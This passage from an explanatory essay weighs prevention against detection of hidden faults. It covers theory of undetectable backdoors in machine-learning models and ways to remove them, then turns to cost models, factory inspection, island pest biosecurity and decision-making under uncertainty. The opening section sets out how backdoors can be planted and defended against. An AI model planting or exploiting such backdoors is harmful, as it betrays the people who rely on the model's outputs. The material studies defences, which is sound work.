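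A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the "VC dimension", a measure of how varied the possible functions are. The defender uses the function's answers on random inputs to predict its answer on the suspect input, repeats this several times, and takes a majority vote. If the prediction differs from the actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. An efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently, but under cryptographic assumptions none exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size.

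These defences depend on a randomly chosen trigger. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger could too easily plant an undetectable backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking them for germs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to introduce methods that remove a backdoor without first checking whether there is one.

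Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already considered some simpler remedies in their 2022 paper. One is to train the suspect model a little further, but they prove that this can fail. For any neural network, there is another of similar size that gives the same answers and that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, does not change at all. Another remedy is to average the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the true answers vary smoothly and the attacker's alterations are smaller than the defender's, but an attacker who knows the size of the defender's alterations can use larger ones.

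*GPM* (2025) gives a simple remedy for a different kind of backdoor. Organisations can protect people's privacy by adding random noise to the statistics they publish. A compromised noise generator could produce noise that looks normal but lets someone who knows a secret direction undo the protection. The remedy keeps the length of each noise vector but gives it a new random direction. This destroys any pattern that depended on the secret direction. Noise from an uncompromised generator already points in a random direction, so the change does not harm it. The new direction must come from a source that the attacker has not compromised.

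Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues start from an older idea, a program that corrects its own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To work out 5 + 9, a user picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program for 5 + 62, which is 67, and 9 − 62, which is 47 after wrapping round. The program then adds 67 and 47 to get 14. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. If the user repeats the process with 101 random numbers and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 99% of the time, though the user never finds out which sums the program gets wrong.

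This example relies on the errors being scattered at random, but an attacker would place them deliberately. The theorems in the 2024 paper cover deliberate placement by requiring the defender's final answers to be practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies.

One theorem covers tasks where the true answer is close to a linear function of *n* input numbers. To get a safe answer for an input *x*\*, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it. Each point, taken separately, is equally likely to be anywhere in the permitted region. The model is accurate in most places, so it is probably accurate at both points, even if the attacker has corrupted every answer near *x*\*. The defender draws a line through the two answers, extends it to *x*\* to get an estimate, then repeats this several times and takes the median.

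This needs no new data, and the number of times the defender must query the model does not grow with *n*, whereas the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch grows at least in proportion to *n*. However, the method loses accuracy. To guarantee an answer within *δ* of the ideal one, the defender needs a model usually accurate to within *δ*/(20*n*). With 100 input numbers, an answer within one unit requires a model usually accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit. The attacker can still control where the answer falls within that one unit. A refined version prevents any consistent bias, but it needs some correctly labelled data whose errors are not malicious.

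The same approach works for polynomials, using a curve through more points, but the errors can grow by a factor of the order of (*nk*²)*ᵏ* for a polynomial of degree *k* with *n* input numbers. With 100 input numbers and a degree of 3, that is about 700 million, before any constant factors.

Another theorem lets the defender recover a whole clean model instead of one clean answer at a time. It applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs, which can always be written as weighted sums of "parities". Each parity depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". The theorem requires the true answers to be close to a function whose weights are all either zero or at least *τ* in size. Any accurate model, with or without a backdoor, must then give noticeable weight to the parities whose weights in that function are not zero. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify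 these parities, then estimates their weights afresh from trustworthy data.

Shallow decision trees meet this requirement. For a tree with at most four questions before each decision, *τ* is at least 1/8. The theorem allows the suspect model an error rate of up to (*τ*/12)², which is only about 1 input in 9,000 when *τ* is 1/8. It also requires every combination of inputs to be equally likely, which is rarely true of real data such as loan applications.

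The black-box theorem of 2022 applies to any model, including a model of a shallow decision tree. Such a model could therefore contain a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers can detect, yet a defender could remove the backdoor using those answers and some trustworthy data. The defender needs to know a good deal about the task but nothing about the backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the model but not the true answers. The defender can check the model's accuracy on a sample of correctly labelled data, but generally has to assume that the true answers have the structure that removal requires.

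Without such structure, removing a backdoor may be no easier than training a new model. If the true answers were completely random, the model's answers on some inputs would give no information about the true answers on the others. The paper shows that querying the suspect model would then be no more useful than collecting a similar number of new examples. The bank can always get rid of a backdoor by discarding the model and training its own on trustworthy data, but it hired an outside company to avoid that expense.

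## Comparing the costs when detection misses some cases

Whether the bank should pay to replace a suspect model depends on how likely a backdoor is, how much harm it could do, and how much of that harm the bank could avoid more cheaply by testing. Most choices between prevention and detection depend on a similar comparison, and a short expected-cost calculation shows which quantities matter.

Suppose that a system has a fault with probability *p*, and that the fault causes a loss *L* if nobody intervenes. Prevention costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk. (Earlier, *r* stood for the chance that a response succeeds in time, but here it belongs to prevention.) The total expected cost of prevention is

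*C* + (1 − *r*)*pL*.

Detection costs *M* and flags the fault with probability *d*. The response to a flag averts a share *s* of the loss, so detection averts a share *ds* on average. The detector also flags sound systems at a rate *f*, and each false alarm costs *F*. The total expected cost of detection is

*M* + (1 − *ds*)*pL* + (1 − *p*)*fF*.

Prevention is cheaper if the first total is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

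*C* − *M* < (*r* − *ds*)*pL* + (1 − *p*)*fF*.

The left-hand side is the extra cost of prevention, and the right-hand side is the extra loss it averts plus the cost of the false alarms it avoids.

### A worked example

In this example, a fault has a 1% chance of being present and would cause a loss of $1 million. Prevention costs $5,000 and removes 90% of the risk. Detection costs $1,000, but it catches 60% of faults and averts half the loss when it does. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems, at a cost of $2,000 each time.

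| Choice | Price | Expected loss that remains | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Prevention | 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Detection | 1 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Detection that catches every fault | 1 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Prevention and detection | 6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6.8 |

Prevention costs the least once losses are counted, even though its price is five times that of detection. Even a detector that catches every fault costs slightly more than prevention, because half the loss occurs before anyone can respond. Improving the response would therefore help more than improving the detector. If the detector still caught only 60% of faults but the response averted 90% of the loss from those faults, detection would cost 5.7, less than prevention.

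Using both safeguards costs 6.8 if they work independently, because each reduces the loss that the other can avert. The detector alone averts an expected loss of 3.0 and costs 1.1, including false alarms. After prevention, only 1.0 of expected loss remains, so the same detector averts 0.3 and still costs 1.1.

The answer also depends on how likely the fault is. With everything else unchanged, the cheapest choice is as follows.

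| Chance of a fault | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.37% | Do nothing |
| 0.37% to 0.65% | Detection |
| 0.65% to 3.7% | Prevention |
| Above 3.7% | Both |

Detection is the cheapest choice only in a narrow range here, partly because the response averts so little of the loss. If the response averted 90% of the loss, detection would be cheapest from about 0.2% to 1.1%.

False alarms add little to the cost of detection in this example, even though there are about eight for every fault the detector catches. But an alarm can be expensive to check. OceanGate would have had to take the *Titan* apart to examine its hull properly. If a false alarm cost 100 instead of 2, detection would cost about 13, which is worse than doing nothing.

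### What a hidden fault does to the comparison

If the fault is hidden and *d* is only 0.05, detection costs 10.8, so it is not worth having. This supports the argument for prevention up to a point. But prevention then has to be cheaper than doing nothing, which requires

*C* < *rpL*.

In the example, *rpL* is 9. Prevention is worth buying at any price up to 7.1 when the detector catches 60% of faults, and up to 9 when it catches almost none. A preventive measure that costs 12 is a bad buy in either case. Poor detection therefore justifies paying somewhat more for prevention, but not an unlimited amount.

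The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 10. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost 1,000 might reasonably pay more than 9 to avoid that chance. The calculation also requires values for *p* and *d*, which are often unknown for the hazards the argument is about.

### Inspecting every part or none

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for his work on quality control, used a simpler version of this calculation for factories that buy parts. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains his rule that a factory should usually inspect either every part or none.

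Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part, *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, and *k* the cost of finding a replacement. If a share *p* of the parts is defective, inspecting all of them costs *k*₁ + *kp* per part, and inspecting none costs *p*(*k*₂ + *k*). The replacement cost is the same either way, so inspection is cheaper when

*p* > *k*₁/*k*₂.

Inspecting half the parts costs the average of the two totals, so it can never be cheaper than both. The same is true of any other fixed share.

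One company tested every integrated circuit in its televisions, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a defective circuit cost $30, so testing would pay only if more than 1% of the circuits were defective. The actual rate was 0.015%, so testing wasted nearly $0.30 per circuit, or almost $18 on a television with 60 of them. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction saved money.

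The rule applies when inspectors find every defect. If they find only a share *d*, the break-even rate rises to *k*₁/(*dk*₂). The store's checks would be worth their cost only if they caught more than half of the mistakes. For a hidden defect with *d* at 0.05, the break-even rate is 20 times as high as with perfect inspection.

Deming's rule also assumes that the factory tests every finished product and that this test catches every product with a defective part. A defect that gets past the first inspection therefore adds a repair cost but never reaches a customer. Without such a test, *k*₂ has to include the harm the defect causes in use, which for an aircraft part could be enormous. According to Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts*, Deming recognised that extreme cases, such as threats to safety, may require 100% inspection.

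The defect rate must also be stable. Papadakis, a supervisor of quality systems in manufacturing, explains that the rule is valid only if the factory monitors its process continuously and excludes any batch made while the process was out of control. Suppose one batch of circuits in 100 is 5% defective and the rest are 0.01% defective. The average is about 0.06%, so a television maker that looked only at the average would inspect nothing. But the whole bad batch would be worth inspecting, and a sample of 60 circuits from it would include at least one defective circuit about 95% of the time. Sampling is then better than inspecting everything or nothing, because each result is evidence about the other circuits in the batch. SPC for Excel therefore warns that a factory following the "no inspection" half of the rule should still inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process is stable.

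Deming's larger aim was to make inspection unnecessary by having factories improve their processes. The Deming Institute's *Inspection is too late* explains that a product's quality, good or bad, is already in it by the time inspectors look at it. If the department store cut its error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, it could stop checking, and its cost per transaction would fall from $0.25 to $0.05 (leaving out replacement costs and the price of the improvement). The Deming Institute adds that inspection data can help show when a process has gone wrong and whether an attempt to improve it has worked. Detection can therefore guide later prevention, a benefit that the expected-cost model leaves out.

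Improvement is not always possible, though. Papadakis analysed several manufacturing examples in which the rule called for 100% inspection, and found that inspection had saved money. In several of them, inspection remained necessary indefinitely because the process did not improve enough.

### Keeping rats off Barrow Island

Barrow Island, off the north-west coast of Australia, is a nature reserve of 235 square kilometres with mammals that are extinct or threatened on the mainland. In 2009 work began there on a natural gas plant, part of Chevron's Gorgon Project, and the government required the project to keep out every non-native species. The black rat was among the most worrying because it can harm native mammals, birds, reptiles and plants.

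Managers can spend money on quarantine, which reduces the chance that a rat arrives, or on surveillance, which means looking for rats on the island so that people can remove them before they spread. If rats spread, managers can try to eradicate them. Quarantine includes cleaning and treating cargo, which is prevention because it works even if nobody knows a rat is inside. It also includes inspecting cargo, which is detection, but the studies of Barrow Island count it as quarantine because it happens before the pest is loose.

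Moore, Rout and colleagues, in *Protecting islands from pest invasion*, modelled an island under threat and looked for the division of spending that minimised the total cost of management and damage. The cheapest plan rarely included both quarantine and surveillance, presumably because spending on one reduces how much the other can save. Quarantine was best if it was more effective than surveillance, or if even a few pests caused large costs. It also became more attractive as eradication became harder. In all these cases, *r* is high or *s* is low.

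Surveillance was best if it was considerably more cost-effective than quarantine and early detection saved a lot. Early detection could save a lot if damage grew in proportion to the number of pests, so that a few new arrivals did little harm. *Preventing pest invasion on islands*, an earlier conference summary by Moore, Rout and colleagues (2009), states that surveillance was the better option in the model for black rats on Barrow Island, whereas managers were spending heavily on quarantine. The researchers suggested that managers tended to avoid risk, and that costs combining management, environmental and social factors were hard to estimate.

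*Allocating biosecurity resources between preventing, detecting, and eradicating island invasions* (Rout, Moore and colleagues, 2011) considers eradication as well as prevention and detection. Avoiding the damage through quarantine or surveillance was more cost-effective if rats were absent, but once they were widespread, accepting the damage could sometimes be cheaper than attempting eradication.

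### The conservation managers' objection

Greenslade, Burbidge and colleagues (2013), in *Keeping Australia's islands free of introduced rodents*, objected to applying these results to Barrow Island. They argued that people had so far eradicated rats only from relatively small islands, mostly without native mammals that the campaign might also harm, and from larger islands that had no such mammals. Barrow Island has many unique and threatened animals. Greenslade and colleagues thought the models were useful for islands with less valuable wildlife, or without native species at risk from eradication, but they wanted Barrow Island to keep both quarantine and surveillance. They accepted that Australia could not protect all of its more than 8,000 islands this strictly.

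Moore and colleagues replied that they had not recommended any strategy for Barrow Island and had used its rats as an illustration. In their view, such models expose assumptions and trade-offs but do not make decisions.

The managers' objection fits into the expected-cost model, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Difficult eradication lowers *s*, because finding rats then averts less of the loss, and irreplaceable wildlife raises *L*. In the worked example, raising *L* from 1,000 to 4,000 makes combining prevention with detection slightly cheaper than prevention alone, at 8.9 against 9.0. A manager who places a higher value on the wildlife could therefore prefer to pay for both without being averse to risk.

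The managers' evidence about eradication is not decisive either. *Zero-tolerance biosecurity protects high-conservation-value island nature reserve* (Scott, McKirdy and colleagues, 2017) mentions that people had accidentally brought black rats to Barrow Island before the gas project and had eradicated them. That success suggests that *s* is above zero, but it doesn't show that people could eradicate rats that had spread across the whole island.

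In *Recent advances of quantitative modelling to support invasive species eradication on islands*, Baker and Bode argue that including a rough cost, with bounds that reflect the uncertainty, is almost always better than ignoring cost. They review models used to plan eradications and find that many give overconfident results because they don't analyse uncertainty. But if cost is left out, an island that nobody can afford to protect may go to the top of the priority list, since larger islands tend to have more species and eradication costs rise quickly with size.

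### How well surveillance finds a few rats

The case for surveillance depends on finding pests while there are still few of them. *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats* describes a test of this in New Zealand, where researchers released adult male Norway rats, one at a time, on forested islands that had no rats. They caught only half of them within two weeks. Permanent surveillance systems did better than responses that started after an alarm. The experiment used a different species of rat on different islands, but it is valuable because the researchers knew that a rat was there, whereas ordinary surveillance records can't show how many rats were missed.

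Mehta, Haight and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal detection and control strategies for invasive species management*, modeled how hard managers should search for an invasive species. They found that the best choice depended mainly on the species' biology and how easy it was to detect. A small population is cheaper to control but harder to find, so *d* tends to rise as a pest spreads, while *s* falls. Suppose an early search finds 20% of invasions in time to avert 90% of their damage, and a late search finds 90% in time to avert 20%. Each averts 18% of the total damage. An intermediate search that finds 60% of invasions in time to avert 60% of their damage would avert 36% of the total, twice as much. A manager who considered only the detection rate would choose the late search.

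Barrow Island's managers used both prevention and detection. Scott and colleagues, several of whom worked for Chevron, describe the results from 2009 to 2015. The project brought in about 12 million tonnes of freight and nearly 700,000 passengers. Staff cleaned, treated and inspected all the cargo, and spent almost 1.5 million hours on inspections. They detected non-native species 1,411 times at the border and 141 times on the island, but found no species that had established itself. Black rats were common at the ports and supply bases, but staff found none on the island.

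This is good evidence that the combined system worked. In at least 45 years before the project, when the island received an average of 2,300 tonnes of freight a year and had only basic precautions, people introduced 32 species of invertebrates and 16 of plants. But the record can't show whether surveillance alone would have been cheaper, because the managers never tried it. The record is also short for judging a rare event. If rats arrive at a steady rate and somebody always notices them, six years without a rat rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one arrival every two years.

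The border inspections were a poor guide to what would get through. Except for plants, the types of organism that inspectors often found at the border were mostly not the types found later on the island. Screening can have this effect because it removes the pests that inspectors are good at finding. Scientists and other specialists had also spent five years assessing the likely threats, but underestimated some of the more common arrivals, such as geckos. Cleaning every container was useful because it didn't depend on their assessment.

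A model of planned searches could leave out some strengths of surveillance. Ordinary workers, trained by the project to look out for unfamiliar species, made 59% of the detections on the island. Scientific surveys accounted for 29%, but they mostly covered the natural areas around the construction site, so the two figures don't show who was better at searching.

Liu (2022), in *Cost-effective management of invasive species*, later reached a different result by modelling another animal, the Asian house gecko, which often travels in cargo and which staff found and eradicated on Barrow Island in 2015. Quarantine was more efficient against the gecko than surveillance or eradication. When the model allowed for large errors in its estimates, a mixture of quarantine and surveillance was more reliable, with more money spent on quarantine. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion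 in *Cost-effective portfolio allocation across quarantine, surveillance and eradication using info-gap theory*. Moore and colleagues' finding that the cheapest plan rarely includes both quarantine and surveillance therefore depends partly on how accurate managers' estimates are.

### When to act without checking

Managers often suspect that a pest is present but don't know. They can treat the site at once, leave it alone, or pay to check first. In this example, treatment costs 20 and always works, an untreated infestation eventually costs 50, and a perfect check costs 4. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

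| Chance that the pest is present | Treat at once | Leave it alone | Check, then treat if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 90% | 20 | 45 | 22 |

Checking is the cheapest choice if the chance that a site needs treatment is between about 13% and 80%. At 90%, treating without checking wastes 20 on one site in ten, an average of 2 per site, while checking costs 4 per site. A check is worth paying for only if its result might change what the manager does and the mistakes it prevents cost more than the check.

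An imperfect check is worth paying for in fewer cases. If it finds the pest only 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the range where it is worth the price shrinks to between about 22% and 50%. If it finds the pest less than a third of the time, it is never worth the price, however unsure the manager is.

Haight and Polasky (2010), in *Optimal control of an invasive species with imperfect information*, studied a version of this problem that repeats over time. A site has no infestation, a moderate one or a severe one, and the manager can't see which. In each period, the manager assigns a probability to each level, chooses whether to monitor, treat, do both or do neither, and then updates the probabilities. This is a partially observable Markov decision process. The manager aims to minimise the total expected cost of damage, monitoring and treatment, with future costs counting for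 slightly less.

*Monitoring as a partially observable decision problem* (Fackler and Haight, 2014) solves the model again and gives its details. A moderate infestation does 10 units of damage per period, and a severe one does 20. Treatment costs 20 and monitoring costs 4. Each period, an untreated clean site has a 20% chance of becoming moderately infested, and an untreated moderate infestation has a 20% chance of becoming severe. Treatment clears a moderate infestation 80% of the time. It clears a severe one 60% of the time and otherwise reduces it to moderate.

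The best policy follows the same pattern as in the simple example. The manager does nothing if the site is probably clean, monitors if the odds are fairly even, and treats without monitoring if an infestation is likely. With these costs, treating and monitoring in the same period is never best, because treatment makes the next state of the site predictable enough that a perfect reading is not worth 4 units.

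Haight and Polasky found that perfect, free monitoring would reduce expected costs by 20–30% compared with no monitoring. The remaining costs would persist because detecting an infestation doesn't remove it. Fackler and Haight calculated that perfect monitoring costing 4 units reduces expected costs by 7–9% for a manager who otherwise has no information, and by 4–5% for one who also learns something from public sightings and from treating the site.

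These percentages apply to one invented site with known probabilities and limited damage. They could be very different for a pest that drives a species to extinction. Waring, Somers and colleagues have since developed a more general method in *When to monitor or control*, which allows a population to be any size, and applied it to tropical fire ants. Their recommendations depend on the estimated number of ants and how uncertain that estimate is.

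Fackler and Haight also found that the timing of a reading matters. In the standard model, a manager sees the site's state after its latest change and just before the next decision. If the reading instead describes the site before that change, expected costs rise by 7–10%, even though the reading is still perfectly accurate.

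## Choosing when the probabilities are unknown

The managers in these models cannot see every pest, but they know how often their checks succeed. Nobody knows this rate for a kind of fault that has never been seen. To measure a detector's sensitivity, testers need examples of the fault, like the rats that the researchers released in New Zealand. Engineers can plant known faults in a system in the same way, but this only measures the detector's sensitivity to those faults, and a hidden fault may differ from them in ways that make it harder to detect.

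Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities, and the worked example of prevention and detection shows how three of them differ. Assume this time that the response to a flag averts the whole loss, so that only the sensitivity *d* is in doubt. In thousands of dollars, prevention still costs 6.0 in total. Detection costs 1 for the detector, about 0.1 for false alarms and 10(1 − *d*) for the faults it misses, which comes to

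11.1 − 10*d*.

Detection is cheaper if *d* is above 0.51, but the company does not know whether it is.

Under the even-weights rule, the company treats every value of *d* in the possible range as equally likely and chooses the option with the lower average cost. Under the worst-case rule, it compares the highest cost each option could lead to and chooses the option where that cost is lower. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best alternative would have cost, and under the regret rule the company chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. If it pays 6.0 for prevention and *d* is 0.9, detection would have cost only 2.1, so the regret is 3.9. If it relies on detection and *d* is zero, it pays 11.1 instead of 6.0, so the regret is 5.1.

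| Measure | Prevention, *d* from 0 to 0.9 | Detection, *d* from 0 to 0.9 | Prevention, *d* from 0.3 to 0.9 | Detection, *d* from 0.3 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Highest cost | 6.0 | 11.1 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Largest regret | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

All three rules favour prevention if *d* could be anything from 0 to 0.9, but only the worst-case rule does if *d* is known to be at least 0.3.

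In this example, the even-weights and regret rules always agree because the cost of prevention is fixed and the cost of detection falls in a straight line as *d* rises. Both rules therefore depend on the middle of the range, whereas the worst-case rule depends only on the bottom. With the top at 0.9, the even-weights and regret rules switch to detection once the bottom rises above 0.12, but the worst-case rule switches only above 0.51. The most useful evidence for the company would therefore be about how badly its detector could perform.

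Such evidence is sometimes available even for unfamiliar faults. A leak lowers the pressure in a sealed tank whatever caused the hole, so a pressure gauge should catch leaks with causes nobody has imagined, provided they are large enough and slow enough. An instrument that looks for one kind of corrosion could miss them. An engineer who claims that *d* is at least 0.3 for unseen faults needs a reason of this sort, rather than just a good record on known faults.

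All of these rules can be manipulated. Suppose the company lists three possibilities as equally likely: the detector catches none, 80% or 90% of hidden faults. The average of *d* is then 0.57 and detection costs 5.4, so the even-weights rule favours detection, but only because the list divides the good outcomes more finely than the bad ones. The worst-case rule depends only on the most pessimistic entry, however far-fetched. Adding an option can reverse the regret rule's ranking of two others, even if nobody would choose the new one.

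### Waiting for better information

A company that cannot estimate *d* might prefer to delay the decision. Economists have worked out the value of delaying when one of the choices is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) also presents it, and considers whether to build a ring road around Paris through public forests.

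OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can preserve or convert to farmland. Conversion is permanent, but an owner who preserves the forest now can still convert it later. Suppose farmland is worth 60 in each of two periods, and the forest is worth 20 in the first. In the second, the forest has a 40% chance of being worth 200, perhaps because someone finds a valuable plant there, and a 60% chance of being worth 20, so its expected value in that period is 92.

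| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Preserve for good | 20 | 92 | 112 |
| Preserve, then decide once the value is known | 20 | 116 | 136 |

Waiting is the best choice because the owner can then keep the forest if it proves valuable and convert it otherwise, which is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 60 = 116 in the second period. An owner who compared only the first two rows would convert the forest. The argument for waiting uses only expected values, so it holds even if the owner does not dislike risk.

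Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. If *V* is the value of the preserved forest in the second period and *D* the value of farmland, the option is worth

E[max(*V*, *D*)] − max(E[*V*], E[*D*]),

where E stands for the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect after learning *V*, and the second is the best the owner can do without learning it. Here the difference is 116 − 92 = 24. It can never be negative, because an owner is free to ignore what they learn. (OECD uses a narrower measure, the gain over the better of the two immediate choices, which is 16.)

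The advantage of waiting comes entirely from learning. If the owner learns *V* before the second period only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 112 + 24*q*, which exceeds the 120 from converting at once only if *q* is above one third. Fisher and OECD both note that, in general, someone who will not learn anything gains nothing by postponing the decision.

This is a serious limit for hazards that stay unobservable. If manufacturers had delayed CFCs by five years in the 1930s, they would probably have known no more about ozone by the end, since the hypothesis that CFCs deplete it came some forty years later. The delay would have postponed both the damage and the benefits of safer refrigerators. A delay does more than that only if someone uses the time for research that could reveal the hazard, which in this case meant atmospheric chemistry.

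Sometimes going ahead is the only way to learn about a risk. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the case for caution can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A small trial may provide information without a full commitment. But some effects appear only at scale. For example, a few hundred refrigerators would not have measurably damaged the ozone layer.

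Inaction can be irreversible too. The OECD points out that a government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it could not recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. The importance of option value also varies. In research the OECD describes on Costa Rican forests, option value justified more conservation, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails if people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less today.

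### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The forest's owner does not know what the forest is worth but can list the possibilities, which someone unaware of one of them cannot do.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist who is deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus in Australia. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it won't. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The worst-case rule would not have helped her, because the worst outcome on her list was a wasted effort. (In the 1920s the moth did destroy the cactus, but some other species that people introduced to Australia to control pests did a great deal of harm.)

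The usual Bayesian method of learning from evidence does not cover the discovery of a new possibility, since it only moves probability between possibilities that are already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the old possibilities should all give up probability in proportion. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that corrosion broke a pump and a 40% chance that fatigue did. Someone then suggests a manufacturing error, and they give it 25%. Corrosion falls to 45% and fatigue to 30%, so corrosion is still one and a half times as likely. In general, if *A* and *B* are two incompatible possibilities from the old list, with probability *P* before the discovery and *P*⁺ after it, then

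*P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*) = *P*⁺(*A*)/*P*⁺(*B*).

Investigators can use the rule and keep what they had learned about corrosion and fatigue, but it does not specify how much probability to give the manufacturing error.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule cannot hold in general, because a new possibility may affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. You had not thought of this possibility, and it makes it less likely that they are having an affair, compared with just being good friends. A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps, first adding the party to the list and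 then revising the other probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the steps that could explain the revision.

Safety engineers may discover something that undermines their reasons for trusting a safeguard, as well as adding a danger to the list. In 1970, a regulator might have thought the odds were two to one that a very stable gas was safer than a reactive one. The ozone hypothesis gave a reason to reverse those odds, because CFCs reached the stratosphere as a result of their stability. Keeping the old odds would have been a mistake.

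People cannot plan for a particular discovery of this kind, since anyone who could describe it would already be aware of it, but they can often predict that they will discover something. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of solar radiation management, a proposal for reducing climate change that would have global consequences scientists cannot now fully predict. In a talk on their joint work, Stefánsson argued that hardly any general rules govern how beliefs should change after such a discovery, but that surprisingly strict rules govern how people can expect their beliefs to change.

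One natural rule is that confidence now should match the average confidence expected after further research. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that a new coating is safe, but expects a year of research to reveal unforeseen problems and lower that confidence to about 80% on average. The engineer already has a reason to be less than 95% confident, even without knowing what the problems will be. The engineer could estimate the size of the drop from the record of similar coatings.

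Some philosophers and economists instead add "something else" to the list of possible outcomes and give it a probability. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* includes "something unforeseen" among the ways humanity could end. A catch-all like this affects a decision only if surprises are more likely, or worse, under one choice than another. There are often reasons to think they are, such as the fact that CFCs persist and spread worldwide.

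People can prepare to some extent for outcomes they have not conceived of by keeping quantities small, leaving safety reserves and choosing things they can undo. Detection can also catch some unforeseen outcomes, as when doctors report any unexplained cluster of illness, but someone still has to recognise the cluster as a sign of trouble.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is meant to give governments a rule for such cases. Under the version San Francisco adopted in 2003, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, the city may not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a sufficient reason to postpone protective measures. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, in *Risk and Safety*, object that the principle assumes a precaution does more good than harm to people's health, which its supporters should prove.

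In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle is logically flawed. If governments must avoid anything that might cause serious harm, they may have to ban a new technology, but they may also have to avoid the ban, since going without the technology might cause serious harm too. The principle then rules out every option. Sunstein thinks it seems useful as a guide only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

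Precautions have caused harm that nobody expected. Karni and Vierø describe how, during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors did not know how the disease spread, so they had no reason to weigh this danger against the nuisance of ants.

The worst-case rule can cause the same problem in the worked example. The figure of 6.0 for prevention assumes that it removes 90% of the risk. If the company is as unsure about prevention as about detection, and thinks prevention might remove none of the risk, the highest possible cost of prevention is 15, compared with 11.1 for detection and 10 for doing nothing. The rule then recommends doing nothing, because the worst outcome is to pay for a safeguard that fails. Anyone who uses the worst case to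 argue for prevention therefore needs evidence that the preventive measure works.

Defenders usually answer Sunstein by narrowing the precautionary principle. San Francisco's version is already narrow, since it only stops the city from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The city may still reject a measure because it would be bad for people's health, so Wildavsky and Wildavsky's objection does not apply to the wording they quote. However, that wording does not specify which measures the city should take.

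Sunstein accepts a more demanding principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, if governments also consider the costs and dangers of the precautions. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed stricter conditions, borrowed from John Rawls's discussion of the worst-case rule. Gardiner argued that people should follow the rule only if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other choices unacceptable. He also requires the threats to be realistic, which excludes merely imagined outcomes.

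These conditions explain why the worst-case rule looks excessive when *d* is between 0.3 and 0.9. A company that follows it may overpay by 3.9 to avoid overpaying by 2.1, and an ordinary company could bear either cost. The conditions are much easier to meet if the loss would bankrupt the company or kill people. Defenders can also demand consistency. If the mere possibility of harm justifies a ban, possible harm from the ban must count too, so a regulator needs a standard of evidence that the danger meets but the ban's side effects do not.

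### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that precaution often makes people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argues that resilience is usually a better strategy than anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do harm.

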